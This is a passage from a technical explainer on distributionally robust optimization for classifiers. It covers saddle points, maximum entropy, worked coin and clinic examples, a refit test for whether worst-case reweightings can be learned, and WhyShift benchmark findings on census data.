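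Without convexity, the loss can depend on whether the modeller or the adversary chooses first. Suppose there are only two classifiers, one that always predicts 1 and one that always predicts 0, and each error has a loss of 1. The adversary can set the share of zeros anywhere from 0 to 70 percent. Always predicting 1 has a worst-case loss of 0.7, and always predicting 0 has a worst-case loss of 1, so DRO can do no better than 0.7. If the adversary has to choose first, its best choice is an even split, on which either classifier has a loss of 0.5. The gap between 0.7 and 0.5 closes if the modeller may also choose between the two predictions at random, because a fair coin is wrong half the time whatever the labels are. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) allows random predictions because they make the set of decision rules convex.

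#### The saddle point

When both the model and the distribution attain their optimum, equality gives a saddle point, a pair $(\theta^*, q^*)$ for which

$$L(\theta^*, q) \;\le\; L(\theta^*, q^*) \;\le\; L(\theta, q^*) \qquad \text{for every model } \theta \text{ and every } q \in \mathcal{Q}$$

By the left inequality, $q^*$ is a worst case for the robust model $\theta^*$. By the right inequality, $\theta^*$ is the best model for $q^*$, so ordinary training on data weighted by $q^*$ could have produced it. Together they show that $q^*$ is the hardest distribution to fit, since for any other permitted $q$

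$$\min_{\theta} L(\theta, q) \;\le\; L(\theta^*, q) \;\le\; L(\theta^*, q^*) \;=\; \min_{\theta} L(\theta, q^*)$$

Statisticians call $q^*$ the least favorable distribution. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the min-max and max-min values can be equal without a saddle point. If the adversary chooses from a compact set of weights, a hardest distribution always exists, but a best model may not. For instance, logistic regression on perfectly separable data has no best model, because scaling up parameters that separate the data always lowers the loss.

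### The link to maximum entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) defines a version of it for any loss function, as the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve under a distribution. Each common loss gives a familiar measure of uncertainty. The table shows three of these measures for a label that equals 1 in 80 percent of cases and for a label that equals 1 in 50 percent.

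| Loss | Generalized entropy | 80/20 labels | 50/50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Shannon entropy, $-\sum_y p_y \log p_y$ | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | $1 - \sum_y p_y^2$ | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Zero-one loss | $1 - \max_y p_y$ | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Grünwald and Dawid prove that at a saddle point the adversary's distribution has the highest entropy in the set. For log loss, they trace the result to Topsøe's 1979 work. They take no position on whether anyone should make decisions this way, and note that minimax methods have problems.

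Farnia and Tse extend the result to prediction from inputs. The relevant quantity is then the conditional entropy, which averages the uncertainty about the label over the inputs:

$$H(Y \mid X) = \sum_x P(x)\, H(Y \mid X = x)$$

If the set of distributions is closed and convex, the loss is bounded, there are finitely many inputs and labels, and a further technical condition holds, one can prove that some robust rule is the best rule for a distribution that maximizes $H(Y \mid X)$. The adversary can increase $H(Y \mid X)$, and so make the data harder to fit, in two ways. It can raise $P(x)$ for inputs whose labels are already uncertain (an X-shift), or it can make the labels at a given input more even (a Y|X-shift).

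One reweighting can both shift weight toward inputs with mixed labels and make the labels at those inputs more evenly split. Suppose half the examples have input A, where 80 percent of labels are 1 and the rest are 0, and half have input B, where every label is 1. The best achievable accuracy is 90 percent. The hardest distribution within a total variation radius of 0.3 moves 0.3 of the total weight from B to the examples of A labeled 0. Input A then has 80 percent of the weight, split evenly between the two labels, and the best achievable accuracy falls to 60 percent. The conditional entropy under log loss rises from 0.25 to 0.55 nats.

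Maximum entropy sometimes leads to a familiar model. Farnia and Tse also study sets that fix the distribution of the inputs and certain averages linking inputs to labels. The robust rule is then ordinary least-squares regression with squared loss and logistic regression with log loss. These constraints preserve enough of the relation between inputs and labels for the model to be useful. A divergence limit has no such constraint, so the adversary can weaken whichever relations require the least divergence to change.

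### A coin with 80 percent heads

The simplest case has a single input, so all examples look alike to the model, and 80 percent of the labels are 1. Under log loss, the best model gives label 1 a probability of 0.8. Its loss is 0.22 on each one and 1.61 on each zero, so the adversary raises the weight of the zeros. To reach an even split, it multiplies the weight of every zero by 2.5 and the weight of every one by 0.625. The radius this requires is

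$$\text{KL: } \tfrac12 \log 2.5 + \tfrac12 \log 0.625 \approx 0.22$$

$$\text{Chi-squared: } 0.2 \times 1.5^2 + 0.8 \times 0.375^2 = 0.5625$$

$$\text{Total variation: } 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$$

No model can then predict the label better than chance. The next table continues past that point. The original model gives label 1 a probability of 0.8.

| Share of zeros | KL radius | Chi-squared radius | Total-variation radius | Loss of original model | Best achievable loss | Best achievable accuracy |
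|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.5625 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.58 | 1.5625 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 100% | 1.61 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0 | 100% |

The original model's loss keeps rising as the share of zeros grows, so an adversary facing that fixed model shifts the labels as far as the radius allows. With a total-variation radius of 0.5, it makes 70 percent of the labels zero, so zeros become the majority. These data are easier to fit than an even split, because a new model that always predicts 0 is right 70 percent of the time. At a radius of 0.8, every label is zero. The original model then has its highest possible loss, but a model that always predicts 0 fits the data perfectly.

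At the robust optimum, the adversary gains nothing by going past an even split of the labels. For any total-variation radius of 0.3 or more, the hardest distribution is 50/50, and the robust model gives each label a probability of one half. With a smaller radius, the adversary can't reach an even split. At 0.2, for example, the hardest distribution has 40 percent zeros, and the robust model gives label 1 a probability of 0.6.

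When one model has a high loss on the reweighted data, another model may still fit that data well. At a saddle point, no model in the class has a lower loss on the adversary's distribution. Kuhn and colleagues make the same distinction for adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to mislead a model. The worst case for a single model is an attack on that model, but an effective attacker wants one that also fools many others.

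Even for the robust model, computing a worst case may not return the distribution that is hardest to fit. A model that gives each of two labels a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on both, so its expected loss is the same under every permitted reweighting. Grünwald and Dawid call such a model an equalizer rule. A solver that maximizes this model's loss could return a distribution with 70 percent zeros as easily as one with 50 percent. The model is the best fit only for the even split, which is the hardest of these distributions to fit.

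Training on the hardest distribution may not produce the robust model either. Under zero-one loss, every classifier is wrong half the time on 50/50 labels, so ordinary training on those labels cannot distinguish between them. Grünwald and Dawid point out that only the classifier that predicts each label half the time is robust when the adversary may choose any distribution. Log loss and the Brier score avoid this problem because each has a single best prediction for any distribution of labels.

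The result also holds beyond the coin example. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) cites a lemma by Martínez and colleagues about an adversary that selects the worst group of a given size. At some critical size, the robust solution becomes the uniform classifier, which gives every class the same probability. For the coin, the group reaches that size at 40 percent of the data, when it contains all the zeros and a quarter of the ones.

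### What survives for neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove a weaker result. Take distributions $P_1, \dots, P_K$ whose expected losses are differentiable, and let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the DRO problem over them. Then there are nonnegative weights $\lambda_k$ that sum to one and satisfy

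$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\, \nabla L_{P_k}(w^*) = 0$$

where $L_{P_k}$ is the expected loss on $P_k$. In other words, $w^*$ is a stationary point of the expected loss on some mixture of the distributions.

Some mixture of the gradients must be zero at $w^*$. Otherwise, some direction would lower the loss on all $K$ distributions at once. A small step in that direction would lower the highest loss, so $w^*$ could not be a local minimum.

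A divergence set contains infinitely many distributions, and Słowik and Bottou add two requirements for such families. The family must be tight, which prevents probability from escaping to infinity, and the gradients must be bounded and vary smoothly. Reweightings of a finite training set are always tight. Since the ambiguity set is closed and convex, the mixture is one of the permitted reweightings.

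Part of the saddle-point property also holds. Applying the same argument only to the distributions tied for the highest loss at $w^*$ gives a mixture that is itself a worst case for $w^*$. But $w^*$ may not be the best model for that mixture, because it is only guaranteed to be a stationary point of the mixture's loss. A stationary point can be a minimum, a saddle or a maximum, and even a local minimum may be far above the lowest loss the network could reach.

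Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter and two losses:

$$L_1(w) = \tanh(1+w) + \varepsilon w^2, \qquad L_2(w) = \tanh(1-w) + \varepsilon w^2$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is positive and very small. One loss rises as the other falls, and the larger of the two is lowest at $w = 0$, where both are 0.76. That point is stationary for the equal mixture, as the theorem requires, but it is a local maximum of the mixture's loss. Moving $w$ far enough in either direction brings that loss close to zero. No other mixture is harder to fit, so every mixture has a model with a loss near zero or below, but no single model has a worst-case loss below 0.76. In such a case, the robust loss is high because the distributions conflict, even though each is easy to fit.

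Słowik and Bottou doubt that this matters much for large networks. If the individual losses all curve upward at $w^*$, so does the mixture's loss, and $w^*$ is a local minimum of it. Studies of large networks have found that the loss along training paths is flat in most directions and curves upward in a few. Słowik and Bottou say that a firm conclusion would need more evidence and a formal framework. They add that algorithms that alternate between reweighting the data and descending on the reweighted loss would not find a local maximum.

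Later theory has a similar limit. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces*, Zhu, Zhu and Xie (2026) develop methods for computing least favorable distributions when the adversary can move examples. Under assumptions that cover many smooth neural networks, they prove that these methods converge to a stationary point. So for a network, theory alone doesn't establish that the adversary's weights at the end of training form the hardest distribution in the set.

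When a very large network reaches nearly zero loss on every training example, its loss is also nearly zero on every reweighting of those examples, so the adversary's choice of distribution makes almost no difference. Słowik and Bottou argue that the result then depends on regularization, which determines which of the many models that fit the training data the method returns. A network can even memorize labels set by coin flips if each example has a unique irrelevant detail. The difficulty of predicting those labels then appears only on held-out data.

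Słowik and Bottou are most concerned about a distribution that the model cannot fit even when trained on it alone. The algorithm keeps raising that distribution's weight, but the model's loss on it does not fall. They conclude that DRO cannot help here, and they recommend first measuring the loss a model can achieve on each subpopulation separately. Subtracting these measurements from the losses as calibration constants can also make distributions of unequal difficulty comparable.

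### The same losses from a group that a model can learn

The coin's labels are unpredictable, but you can't tell that from the losses alone. In a second dataset, 80 percent of labels are again 1, but all the zeros come from one clinic, all the ones come from other clinics, and a column records the clinic. An early model that does not yet use that column, perhaps because of strong regularization, gives label 1 a probability of 0.8 everywhere. Its losses are 0.22 on four fifths of the examples and 1.61 on the rest, exactly as for the coin.

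Examples with equal losses get equal weights, whichever divergence and radius the modeller chooses. At a KL radius of 0.22, zeros carry half the total weight in both datasets. A new model trained on the reweighted coin data has an expected accuracy of 50 percent on further data of the same kind. A new model trained on the reweighted clinic data can reach 100 percent by using the clinic column.

A decomposition in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) explains the difference. For log loss and the Brier score, it splits a group's loss under the best shared model into the lowest loss that a model made for that group could achieve and the discrepancy between the group's own best predictions and the shared model's. If the group is the examples labeled 0, the first part is zero in both datasets, because a model made for that group would always predict 0. The discrepancy remains for the coin, because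 the inputs don't indicate who belongs to the group, but it can fall to zero for the clinic data, where the inputs identify the group. More generally, the paper proves that the better the inputs predict group membership, the closer one model can come to every group's own minimum loss.

A model that can identify a group still cannot predict its labels if they are random. If the clinic had recorded its labels by tossing a fair coin, a model could recognize the clinic's patients and still be right about only half of them. Models that cannot use the clinic column would also fit the clinic's actual data no better than coin-toss labels, and robust training would again lead them to give each label a probability of one half.

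Many datasets contain both learnable groups and noise, and training changes how the adversary divides its weight between them. Suppose a tenth of the examples belong to a learnable minority, another tenth have randomly flipped labels, and both start with the same high loss. Under total variation with a radius of 0.2, the adversary could raise each share to 20 percent. Once the model has learned the minority, only the flipped labels have high loss, so they receive all the added weight, which limits the best achievable accuracy to 70 percent, as in the earlier example. The adversary's weights are useful early in training, when they emphasize the minority, but become less useful as the model improves.

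*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) trains a second model as the adversary. This model gives more weight to the regions of high error that it can identify, so the extra weight tends to go to groups with recognizable features. However, according to the paper, a more expressive adversary may overfit to outliers.

High loss alone does not show whether a worst-case distribution has emphasized a learnable minority or noise. Finding out requires training new models on the reweighted data and testing them on held-out examples weighted the same way, as researchers have done with census data.

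## How can one tell that a worst-case distribution is too hard, and what have such tests found?

The most direct way to tell whether a worst-case distribution is too hard is to train new models on it and measure their accuracy. We call this the refit test. Suppose logistic regression and boosted trees (collections of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) both reach 80 percent accuracy on ordinary census records but only 60 percent on the reweighted ones. The adversary has then probably found data that are hard for any model. If the trees still reach 79 percent on the reweighted records, the distribution is learnable and the robust model fits it badly.

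A reasonable standard is that a worst-case distribution is too hard if it is harder to predict than any real target for which the modeller has data, so the accuracy cutoff varies with the problem. For example, if models trained in each US state reach at least 75 percent accuracy on that state's own residents, a worst-case distribution on which no model exceeds 60 percent is harder than any state.

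### Running the refit test

The test needs source data in three separate parts, here A, B and C.

1. Fit the robust model on part A.
2. Record that model's loss on each example in B, and compute the worst-case weights from those losses for the chosen divergence and radius. Keep the multipliers.
3. Train fresh models on B with these weights. Include at least one simple class, such as linear models, and one flexible class, such as boosted trees.
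4. Record the robust model's loss on each example in C and turn it into a weight $w_i$ with the same formula and the same multipliers. Then compute each fresh model's weighted accuracy, which for a model $g$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in C} w_i\, \mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) = y_i\}}{\sum_{i \in C} w_i}$$

5. Train and score the same classes without weights, first on the source and then on each real target.

Step 4 extends the worst-case distribution to data the adversary never saw. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) points out that KL-DRO reweights the observed examples and adds no new ones. Strictly, then, the worst-case distribution gives held-out examples no weight. But the weight $\exp(\ell/\lambda)$ depends only on an example's loss, so one can compute it for any example. The same is true of the chi-squared weight, $\max\{0, \ell - c\}$.

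The three parts matter because models fit their own training data better than new data. A flexible robust model may have almost no loss on A, so its weights there are nearly equal. It may also have large losses on some of C, so its weights there are very unequal. If a fresh model were trained with A's weights and scored with C's, the training and test distributions would differ. Measuring losses on B and C avoids this because both are new to the robust model. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* similarly scores every model on data separate from its training set, so that overfitting doesn't count as shift. With a linear model and many examples, the difference is small, and the weights that the `worst_distribution` function returns for the training data are a good approximation. With little data, one can rotate the roles of the three parts and average the results.

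In step 5, the model for each real target should be trained on data from that target. A model trained in California may do badly in Puerto Rico even though a local model would do well there. Comparing the refit accuracy with the Californian model's accuracy would make the worst case look more realistic than it is, because refit accuracy measures how predictable a distribution is, while the Californian model's accuracy mostly measures how well that model transfers. The training sets should also be similar in size. Otherwise, small states will look unpredictable only because they have few records.

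### Why the weights must come from the robust model

A short calculation for KL and log loss shows the problem with computing weights from an ERM model instead of a robust one.

Suppose a share $p$ of the examples with a given input have label 1, and the model under attack gives label 1 a probability $\hat p$. Its loss is $-\log \hat p$ on the ones and $-\log(1-\hat p)$ on the zeros. Up to a common constant, KL therefore multiplies their weights by $\hat p^{-1/\lambda}$ and $(1-\hat p)^{-1/\lambda}$, and the odds of label 1 at that input become

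$$\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

An accurate ERM model has $\hat p = p$, so the adversary raises the original odds to the power $1 - 1/\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, that power is negative and the minority label becomes the majority.

Robust training takes the reweighting into account. If $\hat p$ can be set separately for each input and $\lambda$ is fixed, training minimizes $p\,\hat p^{-1/\lambda} + (1-p)(1-\hat p)^{-1/\lambda}$. At the minimum, the predicted odds are the original odds raised to the power $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Putting this $\hat p$ into the formula above gives reweighted odds equal to the model's predicted odds, as a saddle point requires. The power is positive, so the majority label stays the same.

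The table applies both results to the coin with 80 percent ones.

| $\lambda$ | Ones after reweighting by the ERM model's losses | Best achievable accuracy | Ones after reweighting by the robust model's losses | Best achievable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 72% | 72% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% | 61% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% | 57% | 57% |

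With ERM weights and $\lambda = 0.5$, a fresh model scores 80 percent by always predicting 0. The best model had the same accuracy on the original coin, so a refit test would not detect that the distribution reverses the labels. With the robust model's weights, accuracy falls steadily toward 50 percent as the adversary gets stronger.

The formula can also be used to check the test itself. The dro library by Liu and colleagues includes a generator for Duchi and Namkoong's simulation, which separates two classes with a straight boundary and flips some of the labels. If a tenth are flipped, the odds of the correct label are 9 to 1, and at $\lambda = 1$ the adversary reduces them to 3 to 1. The best achievable accuracy is then 75 percent, provided the robust model can give the right probability on each side of the boundary. If boosted trees reach only 65 percent on such data, the fault is in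 the test, perhaps because most of the weight is on too few examples.

### Best achievable loss and regret

The refit also divides the robust model's worst-case loss into two parts. Write $\hat\theta$ for the robust model, $q^*$ for its worst-case distribution and $g$ for any model in the refit classes:

$$L(\hat\theta, q^*) \;=\; \underbrace{\min_{g} L(g, q^*)}_{\text{best achievable loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{L(\hat\theta, q^*) - \min_{g} L(g, q^*)}_{\text{regret}}$$

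A distribution is hard when even the lowest achievable loss on it is high. A model's regret is the amount by which its loss exceeds that minimum, so high regret means some other model would do much better on the same distribution. For the coin reweighted to 70 percent zeros, a model that gives ones a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 1.19, of which 0.61 is unavoidable and 0.58 is regret.

If the refit uses the robust model's own class, regret should be close to zero, because at a saddle point no model in that class does better on $q^*$. Substantial regret in this case suggests that robust training stopped early, or that the loss isn't convex and no saddle point exists. If regret appears only when the refit uses a richer class, the original class was too limited. For example, when a linear robust model has a worst-case loss of 0.69, the labels under $q^*$ might be random, or they might follow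 a pattern that a few splits in a tree would capture. Refitting with trees produces regret only if there is such a pattern.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues use a related quantity to study real shifts. Their relative regret compares a source-trained model's error on a target $Q$ with the lowest error any model in the class $\mathcal F$ reaches there:

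$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Y, f_P(X))]}{\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Y, f(X))]} - 1, \qquad f_P \in \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Y, f(X))]$$

Here $P$ is the source and $\ell$ is zero-one loss, so both expectations are error rates. If a source model has 30 percent error on the target, its relative regret is 200 percent when a model trained on the target could reach 10 percent, and zero when no such model could beat 30. Relative regret is also zero on coin flips, because every model is wrong half the time. Relative regret measures how much training on the target would help. To tell whether the target is too hard, one also needs the denominator, which is the error of the best model trained on the target.

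Liu and Wang's team first computed relative regret for five tabular benchmarks that researchers often use to compare performance across demographic groups. They trained models on the largest group and tested them on the smallest, which in one benchmark were white men and nonwhite women. Relative regret was small in all five, which suggests that the relation between inputs and labels is largely the same across those groups. The benchmarks were therefore of little use for testing how methods cope with changes in that relation (Y|X-shifts).

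### Ways the test can mislead

#### The refit class may be too weak

The accuracy of a refitted model is a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy, because a better model may exist outside the classes tried. For example, suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is yes, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four right, or 75 percent, but a two-level decision tree can get all four right.

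When a table has few distinct rows, one can also compute an upper bound on any model's weighted accuracy. A model must give people with identical inputs the same prediction, so if their labels differ, it can do no better than predict the label with more total weight. Suppose ten people have identical inputs, six with label 1 and four with label 0, and the adversary gives each of the four twice the weight of each of the six. Label 0 then has 8 of the group's 14 units of weight, so no model can exceed about 57 percent accuracy on the group. The average of these bounds over all groups, weighted by each group's total weight, is the bound for the whole sample. The bound is 100 percent for inputs that occur only once, so this method is useful mainly for coarse categorical data.

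#### The mix of labels changes

Accuracy depends on how common each label is, which reweighting changes. Suppose 80 percent of source labels are 1 and the best model is 85 percent accurate. Suppose also that under the worst-case distribution the more common label makes up 56 percent, and the best refitted model is 67 percent accurate. Accuracy falls by 18 points, but in both cases the model avoids a quarter of the errors that would come from always predicting the more common label (5 of 20 points, and 11 of 44). By this measure the inputs are as informative as before, and accuracy falls because the labels are more evenly mixed.

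The test should therefore include the majority-class baseline, which is the weighted accuracy of always predicting the more common label. A refitted model that only matches this baseline has learned nothing useful from the inputs, even if its accuracy looks good.

#### A few examples may carry most of the weight

Heavily weighted data behave like a smaller sample. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

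$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i} q_i^2}$$

which equals $n$ when the weights are equal and 1 when a single example has all the weight. In the example with ten losses, total variation with a radius of 0.2 leaves 6.25 effective examples if the adversary takes all the weight from two easy examples, and 6.8 if it takes it evenly from six. These two reweightings have the same worst-case loss.

For chi-squared, the radius determines the answer exactly. The divergence is the average of $(nq_i-1)^2$, so the average of $(nq_i)^2$ is one more than that, and

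$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho}$$

A radius of 9 therefore reduces the effective sample size to a tenth of the sample. The robust digit classifier had a radius of 50 on the halved scale, or 100 on this one, which leaves an effective size of about 594 out of 60,000 images. For KL, the effective size is at most $n e^{-\rho}$.

Total variation does worst on this measure. At a radius of 0.2, if one example is harder than all the others, it gets a fifth of the weight, so $\sum q_i^2$ is at least 0.04 and the effective size stays below 25 however large the dataset. The refit's score can then change by 20 points depending on whether the model gets one held-out example right. Limiting the weight any one example can receive fixes this. If the adversary has to spread its 0.2 evenly over the hardest 5 percent of examples, each of them gets five times its original weight and the effective size is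 half the sample.

When the effective number of examples is small, the fresh models have less data to train on and their scores are noisy. With 10,000 held-out examples and a chi-squared radius of 99, the effective size is 100, so an accuracy of 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 points.

One can separate the effect of a smaller effective sample from real difficulty by randomly reassigning the same weights among the examples and refitting the model. The effective sample size is unchanged, but the weights no longer depend on loss, so the weighted distribution on average matches the source. If accuracy is 80 percent without weights, 75 with shuffled weights and 60 with the original ones, about 5 points of the drop come from the smaller effective sample and about 15 from the adversary's choice of which examples to upweight.

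#### The weights contain the labels

The adversary computes an example's weight from its loss, and the loss depends on the label. For the evenly split coin, examples labeled 0 have a weight of 2.5 and examples labeled 1 have a weight of 0.625. If the weight is left in as an input, a tree can use it to identify the label and score 100 percent, even though the labels are random. The robust model's loss has to be left out of the inputs for the same reason.

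Resampling can leak labels less visibly. Some software doesn't accept weights, so people draw examples with replacement in proportion to their weight. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same example end up in both the training and test parts. When a dataset is redrawn at its original size and split 80 to 20, a test copy of an example with five times its original weight has at least one other copy in the training part about 98 percent of the time. A flexible model can memorize that copy's label, even a wrong one, which makes noise look learnable. The split therefore has to come before the resampling.

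#### The result depends on how the adversary sees the data

An adversary that maximizes log loss may emphasize different people than one that maximizes errors or the harm from bad decisions. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) compares such adversaries on census tasks that predict employment and income, state by state. Each worst-case distribution hurt performance much more on the metric used to build it than on the others. Distributions built from standard prediction losses systematically emphasized different people than distributions built around the decisions a model would inform. So a low refit score under log loss does not show that the worst case for the model's actual use is equally hard.

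It also matters whether the adversary can see individual labels. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) considers subpopulations of a given size that differ only in chosen attributes, such as age and education. Its method first estimates the model's average loss at each combination of attributes, then uses those estimates to find the worst subpopulation. If the chosen attributes include all the model's inputs, this adversary cannot pick out the mislabeled examples among people with identical inputs. A low refit score can therefore also be checked by replacing each example's loss with the average loss predicted from its inputs, recomputing the weights and refitting. If accuracy recovers, the original adversary was mostly selecting examples whose labels were atypical for their inputs, and if it stays low, the adversary has found inputs whose labels were already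 uncertain.

### What the WhyShift benchmark found

Most evidence on real tabular shifts comes from WhyShift, a benchmark that Liu, Wang and their coauthors built from US census records, traffic accidents and taxi rides. It pairs a source, such as California, with targets such as other states. The 2023 version tested 22 methods, including ERM, DRO, tree ensembles and methods for imbalance and fairness, in more than 86,000 configurations. For each pair, the researchers took the best XGBoost boosted-tree model and split its drop in accuracy into parts due to X-shifts and Y|X-shifts.

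The table shows the seven settings they examined most closely. The last column gives the $R^2$ of a straight line that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across methods and configurations. If $R^2$ is 1, the model with higher source accuracy always has higher target accuracy.

| Task | Source and target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to Y\|X-shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
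| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In the last setting, which is artificial, the researchers drew 80 percent of the source from people aged 25 or under and reversed the proportions in the target, so that only the inputs would shift. Source and target accuracy were closely related in this setting and in the shift over time, but much less so in the five shifts between places.

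Among 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, Y|X-shifts (changes in the relation between inputs and labels) accounted for over half of the fall in 87 percent of pairs, and for over 60 percent of it in 70 percent of pairs. The researchers suspect that the cause is missing inputs, such as economic and political conditions that vary from place to place. A DRO adversary's worst case resembles these real shifts in that it also changes the relation between inputs and labels. But the adversary changes it in whatever way raises the loss most, whereas real places may have different relations that are each quite predictable from local data.

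The benchmark has since grown. In a July 2024 revision, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues report that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that model class and tuning affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius. The August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, reaches the same conclusions using 8 tabular datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations.

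Namkoong's slides give more detail on an analysis of 10,000 DRO models. The analysis related accuracy to the model class, the type and radius of the ambiguity set, the kind of shift, and whether the modeller chose settings by average or worst-case validation performance. Model class mattered most, and trees were by far the most accurate. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent between two census tasks, one predicting whether annual income exceeds $50,000 and the other whether a low-income person has public health insurance. DRO did not reliably raise accuracy even in the worst state, which is much closer to what it is meant to improve.

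These comparisons do not show why DRO does poorly. Its worst-case distribution could be unlearnable, or learnable but unlike the real targets. Poor optimization or the wrong radius would also produce disappointing results, and the 2023 paper found that DRO's performance varied a lot with its settings. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the worst-case distribution itself.

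### The worst case of a Californian model

A chart in Namkoong's slides uses census data to compare the accuracy of logistic regression models trained on each state with accuracy on the worst-case distribution of a DRO model trained in California. Accuracy on the worst case is low, and the worst case doesn't match the real states. According to the slide, accuracy is low even on California, the training state. *Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025), a set of lecture slides, makes a similar comparison for chi-squared DRO on income prediction and calls its worst case too conservative.

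How much this proves depends on which model produced the low accuracy, and the slide's caption fits either a fresh model trained on the reweighted data or the DRO model itself. If it was a fresh model, the result is a refit test, and the distribution is hard at least for that model class. If it was the DRO model, part of the gap could be regret. At an exact saddle point, both models would have the same log loss, because the DRO model would be the best in its class on its own worst-case distribution. Logistic regression is also a fairly weak class for a refit test, and trees might do better on the same reweighted records.

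Despite that uncertainty, the chart shows a real case where a guarantee may be valid but too high to be useful. The ambiguity set may contain every state, but the worst-case distribution, which sets the bound, resembles none of them.

In a second experiment, the researchers did train new models. They trained boosted trees on the worst-case distribution from KL-DRO on the public insurance task, using XGBoost and a similar package, LightGBM, and scored the trees on 50 target states. Accuracy in the worst state improved, but overall target accuracy dropped a lot.

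This experiment covers the training half of the refit test. It scores the trees on real states instead of held-out data with the same weights, so it measures how useful the worst case is for training, not how hard it is to fit. The improvement in the worst state is evidence that the reweighted data contained something learnable, since training on random labels alone would be unlikely to help any state. The large overall loss shows that the same training hurt most of the other states.

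The formula for the reweighted odds suggests one way this could happen. If the robust model can fit the probability at every input, the reweighting never changes which label is more common, so trees trained on enough reweighted data would make the same predictions. With a less flexible model, the reweighting can change which label is more common. Suppose 60 percent of people with some record have label 1, but a linear model gives that label a probability of 0.8. At $\lambda = 1$, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.375, and only 27 percent of the reweighted examples have label 1. Trees flexible enough to isolate that record would learn to predict 0, which is wrong for most such people in the source and in any state like it. Too few effective examples could also have hurt the trees, and training with shuffled weights would measure that effect.

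Liu and Wang's team also developed a procedure that could show where the worst case and the real targets differ. It trains a classifier to tell source records from target records and uses its probabilities to reweight both samples toward inputs that are common in both. It then fits a prediction model to each sample and uses a shallow decision tree to find the inputs for which the two models' predictions differ most. For income in California and Puerto Rico, these were college-educated people in management, business and educational work. Running the procedure with the adversary's reweighted records in place of Puerto Rico's would show whether the adversary changes the labels of the same people. If it does, the worst case could be useful even if it exaggerates the difference, but if it changes labels mainly in unrelated occupations, it would prepare the model for the wrong shift.

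### Images and text

Results on tabular data may not hold for images or text because, as Liu and colleagues point out, pixels and words often contain most of the information needed to determine the label. A photograph with high loss is more likely to be unusual than to have an unpredictable label, and a model trained on more photographs like it may do well. In a refit test, a model could therefore learn an image classifier's worst-case distribution quite well, even at a radius where the worst case for census data can't be learned. The worst-case distribution would still give extra weight to badly labeled images, as it does to badly labeled records.

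*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that research on distribution shift had concentrated on vision and language and paid little attention to tables, although people use tabular models for credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Namkoong concludes in slides that robustness on ImageNet has come from larger training sets, not from changes to the training algorithm. This agrees with the finding that DRO does no better than ERM on tables, but it doesn't show that the worst-case distributions are impossible to fit.

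Large networks also make the test harder to run. They can reach almost zero loss on their training images, so the weights have to come from losses on images they haven't seen. Every refit also means training another network, and the results may vary considerably from one stage of training to the next. *DORO* (2021), which modifies DRO to ignore likely outliers, measured this variation on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. During training with chi-squared DRO, the standard deviation was 8.9 percentage points for average test accuracy and 19.1 for worst-case accuracy. Such variation could make a learnable distribution look too hard after a single refit of an image classifier, so the test would need several runs and a fixed rule for when to stop training.

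## When does training on a too-hard distribution lower accuracy?

Training on a hard distribution lowers accuracy on other distributions if it changes the model's predictions. This can happen when the reweighting changes which label is more common among inputs that the model cannot tell apart. Random labels also make a distribution hard to fit, but the model can still learn the same predictions if the more common label for every input stays the same.

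### Two groups and one rule

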